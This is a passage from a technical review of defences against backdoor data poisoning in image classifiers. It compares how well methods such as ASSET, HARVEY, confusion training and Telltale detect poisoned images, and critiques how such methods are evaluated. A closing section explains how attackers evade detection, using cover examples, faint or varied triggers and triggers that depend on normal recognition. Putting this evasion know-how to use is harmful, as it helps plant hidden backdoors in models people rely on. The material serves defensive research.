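In self-supervised learning, a network first trains on images without labels. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to produce similar vectors for the copies and different vectors for other images. The developer then fits a final layer to a small labelled dataset. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to unlabelled images of one class. Confusion training and forgetting counts both depend on labels, so neither can be used on such data.

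ASSET can use the variance of the scores for both of its steps. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it caught 91.5% of images with a checkerboard trigger, 96.0% with a coloured square, and 97.4% with CTRL, a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies. Its false positive rate stayed below 0.7%. The best alternative caught 73.4% of the CTRL images, but every alternative caught less than 10% of the images with either of the other triggers. The CTRL result is the most informative of the three, because the other two attacks rarely worked even without a defence. Removing the flagged images cut CTRL's success rate from 81.4% to 2.5%. Detection rates stayed above 91% with three other self-supervised training methods.

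In transfer learning, the developer adapts either all of a pre-trained network or only its last layer. The network's latent representations of poisoned and clean images then overlap more than they do after training from scratch, which weakens detectors that look for separate groups in them. On CIFAR-10, ASSET caught at least 95.2% of the poison in each of four tests, two adapting the whole network and two adapting only the last layer. It averaged 97.2%, compared with 70.4% for the best alternative. ASSET trains its own detector, so the defender can update all of the detector's layers even when most of the final model's layers must stay frozen.

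The size of this lead depends on the dataset. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, ASSET averaged 96.8% and confusion training 94.0%. One Blend test lowered confusion training's average on CIFAR-10. The method flagged no images in that test, probably because its class filter found no target class.

### The trusted set must be clean

With only ten trusted images, ASSET still caught 98.2% of BadNets images and 100% of Blend images at a poisoning rate of 5%. Replacing the trusted images with ones from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, hardly changed the detection rate. With photographs of traffic signs, however, the method flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

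A few poisoned images in the trusted set are far more harmful. One among 1,000 lowered the detection rate for BadNets from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.2%. A trusted image with a white square makes the lowering step act on the square too, which cancels the effect the method relies on. A defender who collects trusted images from the same untrusted source as the training data could therefore disable the detector without noticing.

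### Splitting the data again and again

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates low-loss images only once, so it cannot correct a bad selection later. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) proposed ASD, which re-sorts the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool at every epoch. The model trains on the clean pool with labels and on the polluted pool without them.

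The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class. It grows slowly for the first 60 epochs by adding the lowest-loss images in each class, then expands to half of the dataset. In this method, low loss is a sign of clean data because the model has learned mainly from trusted labels. It has not learned to associate the white square with "airplane", so the poisoned frog with that label has a high loss.

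Unusual clean images also have a high loss at this stage. To tell them apart from poisoned images, ASD copies the model and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole suspect dataset, including its labels. The loss on poisoned images falls almost to zero, while the loss on unusual clean images falls much less. ASD then moves the images whose loss fell least into the clean pool and discards the copy.

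An image that enters the clean pool by mistake can leave it at a later epoch, but by then the model may have started to learn the trigger from its label. This lowers the loss on other poisoned images and helps them enter too. The jump to half of the dataset also requires at least half of the data to be clean, and in practice much more, because some clean images are hard to fit.

### Training a model to specialise in the backdoor

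ASD tries to train a clean model and compares the data against it. HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, instead trains a model to learn the backdoor and little else. The reasoning is that a trigger is easier to learn than ten classes of photographs, so this model should be easier to train and more reliable than a clean one. HARVEY needs no trusted data.

The defender trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs and keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. A new network then goes through 20 rounds of the following steps:

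1. It trains for ten epochs on the images selected so far, with the same sign-flipping rule as Anti-Backdoor Learning but a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.5.
2. It spends one epoch unlearning the images judged clean in the previous round, skipping any that it already misclassifies.
3. It scores the whole dataset, and the defender treats images with a low loss as poisoned.
4. The half of those images with the lowest loss becomes the training set for the next round.

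HARVEY scores images by reverse cross-entropy, the loss that LoSplit uses on graphs. Because this loss has a fixed maximum, the defender can split the data at half that value, according to whether the model gives the label a probability above 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, so the defender would have to guess a threshold.

Most of the tests poisoned 10% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 images, so at most 20% of the first half can be poisoned. In a test with the Blend attack, retraining on that half and unlearning the rest gave a model whose 10,000 lowest-loss images contained a much higher share of poisoned images, though at most 50%. The split was stable from about round 10. In the set that HARVEY finally rejected, 69.8% of the images were poisoned, and the paper reports no Blend images in the data HARVEY kept.

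Used alone, the last model would also reject most real airplanes, because it is so biased towards the target class that it gives them low losses. HARVEY therefore checks the rejected images with the model from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary features, and moves any with a high loss back into the clean set.

The table shows the final results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The false positive rates follow from the reported shares of poison.

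| Attack | Poisoned share of rejected images | Caught | False positive rate | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 55.7% | 100% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Trojan | 74.6% | 99.8% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Blend | 69.8% | 100% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| CL | 60.7% | 99.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Dynamic | 67.6% | 100% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 67.4% | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.2% |

Accuracy on clean images averaged 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. The whole procedure took 57 minutes, while ordinary training took 31. Without unlearning, accuracy in the WaNet test fell to 80.9% and the attack succeeded 8.1% of the time.

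HARVEY sets no explicit limit on the poisoning rate. At 20%, it still stopped the attacks, but accuracy fell below 90% for Blend and WaNet. It assumes that the first half contains a higher proportion of poisoned images than the whole dataset. Every round scores the whole dataset again, so a poisoned image left out of the first half can be selected later. But if the model learns clean images first, as it did with Narcissus and a source-specific white square in earlier experiments, the first half could contain a lower proportion of poisoned images than the whole dataset. The later rounds might then increase the proportion of easy clean images and unlearn the backdoor. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* does not test either attack.

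### Making the model forget the clean majority

*Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting* (Yan and You, 2026) starts with a model that has already learned the backdoor and makes it forget ordinary images. The defender needs a trusted set 2% to 5% the size of the dataset, or 1,000 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The model trains for five epochs to maximise the entropy of its predictions on these images, so that it becomes unsure about them.

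The trusted set is too small to make the model forget everything, so the defender enlarges it. After the first five epochs, the 10% to 20% of suspect images with the highest entropy join the trusted ones in a forgetting set. For another 50 epochs, training minimises

average loss on the remaining suspect images − 3 × average entropy on the forgetting set

Most of the remaining suspect images are clean, and the first part of the formula still trains the model on their labels. The method works only if forgetting also carries over to these clean images. If the model can't distinguish a clean truck in the forgetting set from a clean truck outside it, the two parts balance when the model gives "truck" a probability of about 27% and each of the other nine labels about 8%. The entropy is then 2.18, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. The entropy for a frog with a white square can stay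 near zero, because the forgetting set contains few or no white squares.

Finally, the defender uses k-means to split all the entropies into two groups and flags the images in the low-entropy group. With 5% poison on CIFAR-10, the method caught 100% of BadNets images, 99.98% of Blend, 99.83% of SIG and 97.32% of WaNet. On average, it caught 99.28% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones, compared with 96.27% and 5.45% for ASD. For two harder attacks, Adaptive Patch and SSDT, Yan and You report only results after retraining, when neither attack succeeded more than 1.5% of the time.

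They also compared maximising entropy with assigning wrong labels as ways of making the model forget. BDE, an existing defence that changes the labels of trusted images, caught 92.59% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 2.90% of the clean ones. Against the Blend attack, the entropies of poisoned and clean images overlapped under BDE but were clearly separated under reverse forgetting. This may be because random wrong labels push the model in a different direction with each batch, while maximising entropy always pushes it towards giving every class equal probability.

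The method assumes that poisoned images are a small minority. If some of them enter the forgetting set, the model starts to forget the trigger too. The damage from leaked poison was small in these tests. The attack success rate after retraining was 0.5% with 5% Blend poison and 20% of the dataset added to the forgetting set, and 2.6% with 20% poison and 30% of the dataset added. When too few images were added, the model forgot less and the defender discarded more clean data.

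At a poisoning rate of 1%, reverse forgetting still caught at least 98.5% of BadNets, Blend and SIG images. Yan and You report no tests at lower rates or on an unpoisoned dataset. The lack of a test on unpoisoned data matters because k-means always returns two groups, even when there is no poison.

### What interventions add to a record of training

A loss curve or a forgetting count shows how an example behaved in one training run. If a poisoned image and a difficult clean one have the same record, studying that record more closely won't separate them. An intervention can, because it changes what the model has learned and tests whether the example's label still fits. This gives evidence that the label depends on something other than the image's ordinary content, although a natural shortcut in clean data could produce the same result.

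These methods require more choices that the defender can't check. ASD has at least nine settings and HARVEY about eight, not counting those of the final training run. Some leave little room for error. HARVEY uses 0.01 both as its loss threshold and as the weight on unlearning. Raising the threshold to 0.02 made it missort Dynamic images, and raising the weight to 0.015 or more reduced either accuracy or the quality of the split. In reverse forgetting, lowering the weight on entropy from 3 to 1 raised the false positive rate for WaNet from 0.24% to 1.83%, and raising it to 5 lowered the detection rate from 97.3% to 95.4%.

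Researchers can see these effects because they know which images they poisoned. A defender could plant a known trigger in a copy of the dataset and tune the settings on that copy, but the best values for one trigger may be wrong for another. For example, HARVEY's higher threshold caused the most trouble with triggers that change from image to image, so a defender who tuned it on a white square might have missed the problem.

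## Comparisons across trigger types and on clean data

Studies of these methods differ in poisoning rate, network and number of trusted images, so detection rates from two papers may not be comparable. Most of these differences disappear when one team runs several methods on the same poisoned data. Comparing several teams' results for the same method also shows how much it depends on the setup.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning at low poisoning rates

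Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates low-loss images and then unlearns them. According to Abad and colleagues, it is one of the five defences that other papers most often compare against. Qi and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with about as little poison as each attack needed to work, and the last column of the table gives the attack success rates that remained. The other columns give results from the original paper and from Zhao and Wressnegger's tests of ABCS.

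| Attack | Original paper, 1% poison | Zhao and Wressnegger, 5% poison | Low-rate tests (poisoning rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.7% (0.3%) |
| Blend | 8.6% | 35.0% | 6.9% (0.3%) |
| Trojan | 3.2% | | 3.3% (0.3%) |
| CL | 0% | 1.5% | 13.8% (0.3%) |
| SIG | 0.01% | | 29.0% (2%) |
| Dynamic | 13.4% | 3.1% | 95.8% (0.3%) |
| ISSBA | | 1.0% | 99.6% (2%) |

The defence still worked against BadNets, Blend and Trojan with only 150 poisoned images in the dataset, but not against Dynamic or ISSBA.

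A lower poisoning rate probably explains part of the gap for Dynamic. In the logistic regression example, a trigger must be 4.4 times as strong as a class feature to be learned first at a 1% poisoning rate, and about 8 times as strong at 0.3%. But SIG had twice as much poison as in the original 1% test and still did far better against the defence. ISSBA, at 2%, had less than half the poison that Zhao and Wressnegger used, but 1,000 poisoned images are plenty for the defence to find.

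Qi and colleagues also used different settings from the original method. They expected little poison, so they isolated only 0.1% of the dataset, or 50 images instead of 500. They used flooding, the alternative loss formula, with a threshold of 0.3 for 15 epochs, while the original method flipped the sign of the loss at 0.5 for 20 epochs. Their network was a ResNet-18, which is much larger than the original WideResNet-16-1. When only 50 images are isolated, a few dozen very easy clean images could make up most of them, leaving few poisoned images for the unlearning step to use in removing the trigger. Because all these settings changed at once, we can't tell from the results which change mattered most.

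The results also vary widely between runs. Each figure from Qi and colleagues is the mean of three runs, and for SIG the standard deviation was 31.9 percentage points, larger than the mean. For Dynamic on the GTSRB traffic signs, the mean was 68.5% and the standard deviation 54.6 points, which is only possible if two runs were close to 100% and the third was about 5%. The defence therefore failed twice and worked once, and a defender who ran it once could have seen either result.

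### Narcissus and source-specific backdoors

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale, their own detector, with ASSET and confusion training on two attacks that break common assumptions about poison, and on a clean CIFAR-10 training set. In the source-specific attack, poisoned images made up 2% of the data and cover examples made up 4%.

| Method | Narcissus: caught | False positive rate | Source-specific: caught | False positive rate | No poison: false positive rate |
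|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 90.72% | 1.46% | 73.38% | 37.52% | 37.02% |
| Confusion training | 12.00% | 8.31% | 96.80% | 2.35% | 6.59% |
| Telltale | 96.00% | 0.61% | 97.55% | 0.45% | 1.24% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, Narcissus alters 25 images, so each one found adds four percentage points to the detection rate. Confusion training found three of them, Telltale 24 and ASSET about 23. Gao and colleagues report Telltale's rate as 96% in their text and 95.52% in their chart. Neither 95.52% nor ASSET's 90.72% corresponds to a whole number of images out of 25, so both may be averages over several runs.

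A difference of one image is too small to show that Telltale is better than ASSET at finding Narcissus. If Telltale found 24 of 25 images in a single run, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 80% to nearly 100%, which includes ASSET's result. The false positive rates are much more precise because they are based on almost 50,000 clean images.

Confusion training's failure on Narcissus is better established, because three teams found it independently.

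On the source-specific backdoor, the ranking reversed and confusion training did better than ASSET. ASSET missed about a quarter of the poisoned images and flagged more than 18,000 clean ones. The dataset contained only 2,000 cover examples, so they can explain only a small part of these false positives. Neither method is therefore a safe choice for a defender who doesn't know the attack.

### Results by trigger type

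Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors, including AGPD, confusion training and their own detector, SCR, on twelve attacks. SCR inspects a finished model. It rebuilds each image's latent representation as a mixture of the representations of trusted images from the same class, then checks whether the parts it can't rebuild share a direction within a class.

The next table combines their CIFAR-10 results with those from earlier sections. A range covers the results of every team that tested the pair with ordinary training from scratch, and a dash means none of these studies tested it. "Lowest loss" refers to Yuan and colleagues' tests of Anti-Backdoor Learning as a detector. Poisoning rates differ between cells, so small differences in results mean little.

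| Trigger | Lowest loss | Confusion training | ASSET | Telltale | AGPD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 90% | 95–100% | 99% | 100% | 71–90% | 98% |
| Overlay (Blend) | 82% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 19% | 96–97% | 91% | 97% | 98–99% | 100% |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | 67% | 97–100% | 96% | 97% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Reduced colours (BPP) | – | 0% | – | – | 97% | 100% |
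| Clean-label: stripes (SIG) | 91% | 99–100% | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label: CL | – | 100% | 96% | – | 0% | 100% |
| Clean-label: Narcissus | – | 0–22% | 91–92% | 96% | – | – |

Ranking by loss is the weakest method on triggers that vary with the image. The other methods mostly either detect well or fail almost completely, and whether the attack changes labels doesn't predict which will happen. Confusion training detected every image poisoned by CL but missed most of those poisoned by Narcissus, though both attacks keep the correct labels.

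AGPD caught none of the poisoned images from the CL attack and flagged 15.7% of the clean ones. That is more than one whole class, so it must have treated at least two classes as targets. It also caught no poisoned images from COMBAT, a clean-label attack that uses a trained network to make its triggers, and flagged 18.2% of the clean images. It caught every SIG image, as it had in the original AGPD paper, but its false positive rate rose from 0.04% in that paper to 11.6% here.

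A detector can also catch nearly all images with a given trigger on one dataset and almost none on another. FTrojan hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. With 5% FTrojan poison, confusion training caught 100% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, none on CIFAR-100, and 100% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. AGPD caught 71% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 99.7% on Tiny ImageNet. The table above would therefore look very different for CIFAR-100, and most of its results have never been checked on that dataset.

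Confusion training's mean detection rate across nine attacks on CIFAR-100 was 62%, but it caught at least 77% of the poison in six of them and none in the other three. The mean is therefore a poor guide for a defender, who faces only one or a few attacks.

SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in all 30 combinations of attack and dataset without using any record of training. If other teams can reproduce this, it weakens the case for monitoring or disrupting training, at least when a defender has trusted images. However, Yang and colleagues did not test Narcissus or compare SCR with Anti-Backdoor Learning, ASSET or Telltale.

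### Data without poison

Most datasets that a data company screens probably contain no backdoor, so a detector's behaviour on clean data matters at least as much as its detection rate. Qi and colleagues included an unpoisoned dataset in their main comparison and reported a false positive rate of 2.2% for confusion training on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues incorrectly write that Qi and colleagues did not explicitly test this. The table gives Qi and colleagues' results for six detectors.

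| Detector | Clean CIFAR-10 flagged | Clean GTSRB flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency scan | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Confusion training | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| SCAn | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| SPECTRE | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0% | 39.1% |

The frequency scan was the best of the six methods on CIFAR-10 photographs but nearly the worst on traffic signs, so a low false positive rate on one kind of data does not guarantee a low rate on another.

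Confusion training flagged 12.5% of clean CIFAR-10 when Qi and colleagues cut the reserved set from 2,000 images to 250. Gao and colleagues reported 6.59%, which is between the results for those two set sizes, so a smaller reserved set could explain their figure. On other clean data, the method flagged 4.0% of the Ember program files and 0.1% of ImageNet.

Deleting even a small share of images can noticeably reduce accuracy. After confusion training removed 2.2% of clean CIFAR-10, a retrained model was 92.2% accurate, down from 94.1%. Removing 12.5% gave almost the same accuracy, 92.1%. One possible reason is that the class filter concentrates the deletions. If all 1,100 images in the 2.2% case came from one class, that class would lose more than a fifth of its examples.

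Anti-Backdoor Learning always unlearns some training examples, and in these tests that lowered its accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 91.6%, against 94.1% for ordinary training. On clean traffic signs it was 84.0%, against 97.0%. The original paper reported drops of only 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points.

#### Why ASSET flags a third of a clean dataset

ASSET flagged about 37% of the clean images in three different situations: on unpoisoned data, against the source-specific backdoor, and in the ASSET paper's BadNets test without the inner step that concentrates the poison. The cause may be ASSET's threshold rule, which fits a bell curve to the lower half of the losses.

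Suppose the dataset contains no separate poisoned group, and the losses form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The lower half then has a mean 0.80 below the overall mean and a standard deviation of 0.60. A cut-off two of the lower half's standard deviations above its mean is only 0.41 above the overall mean, and 34% of all images have losses above it. ASSET's cut-off may differ, but any rule of this kind will flag a large part of a dataset when its detector fails to separate a poisoned group from the rest.

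#### Screening whole classes first

SCR flagged nothing in the clean versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It examines individual images only in classes whose shared deviation is far larger than usual, and no class in the clean data met that criterion. When Yang and colleagues removed only this screening step, the average false positive rate in their poisoned datasets rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%.

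Like confusion training's class filter, screening leaves all the poison in the data if it misses the target class. It also assumes that the target class stands out from the others, and Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker targets only one class.

Even when screening finds the target class, its false positives are concentrated there. Models trained after SCR's filtering had nearly the same overall accuracy as models trained after perfect removal of the poison, but they were 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the target class.

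### How many flagged images are poisoned

The poisoned share of the flagged images depends on the poisoning rate r as well as on the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F:

share = r·T / (r·T + (1 − r)·F)

The table applies this to a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, using Gao and colleagues' results.

| Test | Poisoned images | Caught | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
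|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training, Narcissus | 25 | 3 | 4,153 | 0.07% |
| ASSET, Narcissus | 25 | about 23 | 730 | 3% |
| Telltale, Narcissus | 25 | 24 | 305 | 7% |
| Telltale, BadNets | 500 | about 500 | 84 | 86% |
| Telltale, no poison | 0 | 0 | 620 | 0% |

Telltale caught nearly all the poisoned images in both attacks, but they made up 86% of the images it flagged on BadNets and only 7% on Narcissus, mostly because Narcissus used less poison. With the accuracy it had on BadNets, Telltale would have caught all 25 poisoned images on Narcissus and flagged about 85 clean ones, so 23% of the flagged images would have been poisoned. For that share to reach 50%, a detector that caught 24 poisoned images could wrongly flag only 24 of the 49,975 clean ones, a false positive rate of about 0.05%. None of the three methods came close to that rate on Narcissus.

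The number of flagged images also can't be used to tell whether a dataset is poisoned. Telltale flagged more images in the clean dataset than in either poisoned one. In Qi and colleagues' tests, confusion training also flagged more images in clean CIFAR-10 (about 1,100) than when the data contained 150 BadNets images (about 650). With no poison to concentrate, the later rounds of confusion training probably concentrate easy clean images, which the model then continues to recognise.

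Suppose a company screens 100 datasets, one of which contains 500 BadNets images while the other 99 are clean. At Telltale's rates, the clean datasets would produce about 61,000 flagged images and the poisoned one 584, so fewer than 1% of all flagged images would be poisoned.

Records of who contributed each image would help a company identify the attacker. Suppose 100 people each supplied 500 images, and one of them supplied all 25 Narcissus images. If the false positives are spread evenly, Telltale would flag about three images from each honest contributor and about 27 from the attacker. An attacker who used 25 separate accounts would defeat this check.

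### Who runs the tests

In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own new method had the best overall result. Confusion training came first in Qi and colleagues' tests, ASSET in the paper of the same name, Telltale in Gao and colleagues' tests, and SCR in Yang and colleagues'. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know how to set up their own method, develop it on the attacks they later report, and have less reason to investigate when a rival method fails.

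Small choices in the experimental setup can then decide how detectors rank. Yang and colleagues gave confusion training 300 reserved images on CIFAR-10, where the method normally uses 2,000. They also excluded attacks that succeeded less than 80% of the time without a defence, which removed three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Other choices favour competing detectors. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, and Qi and colleagues gave SentiNet, another older detector, the locations of the patches.

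Telltale's results are weaker in places than Gao and colleagues' abstract states. The abstract gives a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all evaluations, but the paper reports 0.75% on ImageNet and 1.24% on clean CIFAR-10. The abstract also gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate, but the rate for spoken digits is 94.65%.

Abad and colleagues' review of 183 papers suggests that these problems are common. Most papers test between one and five attacks, most often BadNets and Blend, and usually use about three datasets. Few papers test clean-label attacks or networks outside the ResNet family. Only about 5% report running times, and most don't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

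Abad and colleagues also ran their own tests of 15 defences on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with nearly 2,800 successful runs. Results on the digits often did not hold on the harder datasets. Anti-Backdoor Learning destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet. BaDExpert, which relies on the same premise as confusion training, preserved accuracy but often left the backdoor working. Only Meta-Sift, which searches suspect data for a clean subset, kept accuracy high on ImageNet while reducing attack success to 1% or less.

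Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are, whereas the inventors' own tests are biased in the defences' favour. However, a real defender is in much the same position as Abad and colleagues, because they cannot tune a defence against an unknown attack. The 15 defences tested did not include confusion training, ASSET, Telltale or AGPD.

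They also repeated one experiment ten times, using CIFAR-100 with a 0.5% BadNets poisoning rate. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Single runs, and even averages of three, are therefore weak evidence for ranking methods that differ by a few points.

Only about 58% of the reviewed papers tested an attacker who knows the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

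## How attackers weaken the signals

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can try to design poisoned examples that score like clean ones on that measure. This usually has a drawback for the attacker, as the table shows.

| Signal | What weakens it | What it may cost the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss in early epochs | A trigger that doesn't always lead to the target class | The trigger works on fewer inputs, or less often |
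| Unusual shape of the loss curve | Poison that the model learns at the same speed as clean data | Trial training runs, whose results may not carry over |
| Unusual gradient direction | Poisoned images that stay close to clean images of the target class | A weaker backdoor |
| Few forgetting events | Poisoning the images that the model keeps forgetting | A trial run to find those images |
| Fit that survives disruption | A trigger that depends on normal recognition | A trigger tied to particular classes or features |

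### Cover examples

Cover examples make the trigger a less reliable clue. In the logistic regression example, they reduce the trigger's contribution to (r − c)·a², where r is the poisoned share of the data and c is the share of cover examples. If poisoned and cover examples each make up 0.3% of the data, and the cover examples all come from other classes, their effects cancel out on the first training step. The model then has no early incentive to use the trigger, however strong it is. A deep network can still learn the backdoor later by combining the trigger with other details of the image.

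Qi and colleagues tested three attacks that use cover examples. TaCT ties the trigger to one class. Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend also weaken or split up the trigger in the training images. Every column of the table gives attack success rates except the one on the poison that confusion training caught.

| Attack | No defence | After Anti-Backdoor Learning | Caught by confusion training | After confusion training |
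|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 99.6% | 99.0% | 100% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive Patch | 100% | 99.9% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive Blend | 84.8% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 2.2% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive Patch | 53.4% | 74.7% | 94.2% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive Blend | 93.9% | 83.9% | 98.3% | 0.3% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning made two of these attacks more successful. It also cut accuracy on clean images from 94.0% to 85.7% in the CIFAR-10 test of Adaptive Blend. A possible explanation for both results is that most of the low-loss images it isolated were clean, so it unlearned some of the model's ability to classify clean images and left the backdoor intact.

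These attacks were designed to stop poisoned and clean images from forming separate groups inside the network. Defeating a loss-based defence was a side effect, but it may be more robust than the intended effect. SCAn, a detector that looks for separate groups, caught no Adaptive Blend images on CIFAR-10 when Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the data, but caught 99.2% of them when Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10%. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, picking the images with the lowest loss still found only 0.1% of the poisoned images.

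Cover examples can weaken the attack itself, to varying degrees. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive Patch worked every time, as an ordinary patch did, but on traffic signs it worked about half the time, while an ordinary patch worked 100% of the time. TaCT keeps its success rate on images from a chosen class but rarely works on others. When Gao and colleagues planted a source-specific backdoor in traffic-sign data, it worked on every sign of the chosen class but on only 0.26% of the other signs that carried the trigger.

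Cover examples may also make an attack easier to defeat. With only 250 reserved images, confusion training missed about 24 of the 150 poisoned images in an Adaptive Patch attack, yet the trigger worked 0.6% of the time on a model trained on the remaining data. After a detector removes most of the poison, any remaining cover examples train the next model to ignore the trigger.

Gao and colleagues used Adaptive Blend to test Telltale, with 150 poisoned images and 150 cover examples in CIFAR-10.

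| Method | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telltale | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Confusion training | 93.5% | 4.9% |
| ASSET | 65.3% | 24.6% |

Telltale found 143 of the 150 poisoned images, but it also flagged about 980 clean ones, so only about one in eight flagged images was poisoned. Its false positive rate was more than ten times the 0.17% it had on an ordinary patch. The attack was fairly weak, succeeding 73.8% of the time before any defence.

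### Weak and varied triggers

A fainter trigger keeps a poisoned image closer to the clean one it came from, so the network processes the two similarly. Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD on a trigger pattern at three strengths, measuring a class's spread from either the single farthest image or the 200 farthest. Because of this similarity, AGPD failed to find the target class when the pattern was faint and it used only the single farthest image.

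| Blending weight of the pattern | Attack success | Caught, one farthest image | Caught, 200 farthest | False positive rate, 200 farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 51.2% | 0% | 99.5% | 11.0% |
| 0.3 | 88.3% | 0% | 100.0% | 0.9% |

When AGPD used the 200 farthest images, only the version of the attack that hardly worked avoided detection. How much effectiveness an attacker must give up to avoid detection therefore depends on this setting, which the defender has to choose before seeing the attack.

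The middle row is less reassuring than its detection rate suggests. The target class scored 7.06, slightly below AGPD's threshold of about 7.4, so the main rule should have treated it as clean. The second rule, which flags any class with a large enough spread, may have caught it. More than a tenth of the clean data were false positives, so AGPD must have deleted clean images from more than one class.

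Varying the trigger from image to image also weakens the early-loss signal, because the poisoned images reinforce one another less. Such attacks can require more poisoned images. Qi and colleagues tried to use the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well on CIFAR-10. They used 0.3% for an ordinary patch, 2% for ISSBA and 5% for WaNet. The Dynamic attack also varies its trigger, but it worked 99.3% of the time at 0.3% poisoning, and Anti-Backdoor Learning hardly weakened it.

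How well a varied trigger hides also depends on the clean data, which the attacker may not control. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, picking the lowest-loss images found 18.9% of WaNet poison on CIFAR-10 but 94.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 200 equal classes, each makes up only 0.5% of the data, so the model trains much less on each one. By the arithmetic of the logistic regression example, a trigger at 10% poisoning must be about 1.3 times as strong as a class feature to be learned first when there are ten classes, but only about 0.3 times as strong when there are 200. The attackers in these WaNet tests also had some control over training.

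### Triggers that depend on normal recognition

An attacker can try to defeat confusion training with a backdoor that depends on normal recognition. In an all-to-all attack, for example, the trigger changes each label to the next class, so a model has to recognise a truck before it can give a triggered truck the label the attacker wants.

The same design removes the early drop in loss. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* concludes that loss is unreliable for defence because the attacker can freely choose the number of target classes. Yuan and colleagues' detection results on CIFAR-10 support this. Each cell gives the attack success rate without a defence, followed by the share of poisoned examples that were among the lowest-loss examples.

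| Trigger | One target class | Five target classes | Ten target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 93.8%, 89.7% found | 80.3%, 1.2% found | 74.4%, 2.5% found |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | 97.1%, 67.4% found | 92.4%, 11.5% found | 87.8%, 0.1% found |
| Overlay (Blend) | 99.8%, 82.1% found | 91.6%, 2.1% found | not tested |

All three attacks succeeded less often with more target classes, but part of that drop doesn't reflect a weaker backdoor. An attack can only produce the intended label when the model recognises the picture, and these models misclassified 6% to 9% of clean images. Blend with five targets succeeded on 91.6% of images in a model with 93.6% accuracy, so ordinary mistakes explain most of its failures.

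Using several target classes hides the poison less well if each class has its own trigger. In a test with five triggers and five targets, the lowest-loss images included 50.1% of the poison. Each trigger led to only one label, so the model could learn that link without recognising the picture.

An all-to-all attack only partly evaded confusion training. When Qi and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, the method caught 86.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack still worked 5.7% of the time. They suggest that poisoned images always lie outside the normal range of clean data, so a network can learn to fit them separately even when its normal recognition fails.

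If that explanation is right, attackers might also evade detection by not adding any foreign pattern. Qi and colleagues tested this by using image rotation as the trigger, again with 1% poison. Confusion training caught 83.6% of the rotated images and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones, and the attack worked 7.2% of the time after retraining. Detection was worse than for any of the eleven standard attacks on CIFAR-10, but still good enough to remove most of the backdoor.

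Confusion training has more difficulty detecting triggers that resemble natural features of the target class. For example, if the target class is airplanes and the trigger resembles part of an airplane, the training that breaks the link between airplanes and their label will also weaken the trigger. This is a likely reason why confusion training misses most Narcissus images, and it is the reported reason why it fails on Grond at poisoning rates below 5%. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that if a trigger were identical to a natural feature, no detector could find it from the data alone.

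One test may detect a trigger that another misses. When Alex and colleagues used Narcissus as the only attack on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 75.6% without a defence and 81.6% after Anti-Backdoor Learning. BaDLoss, which also counts slow learning as a sign of poisoning, reduced the rate to 0.7%.

### Choosing which images to poison

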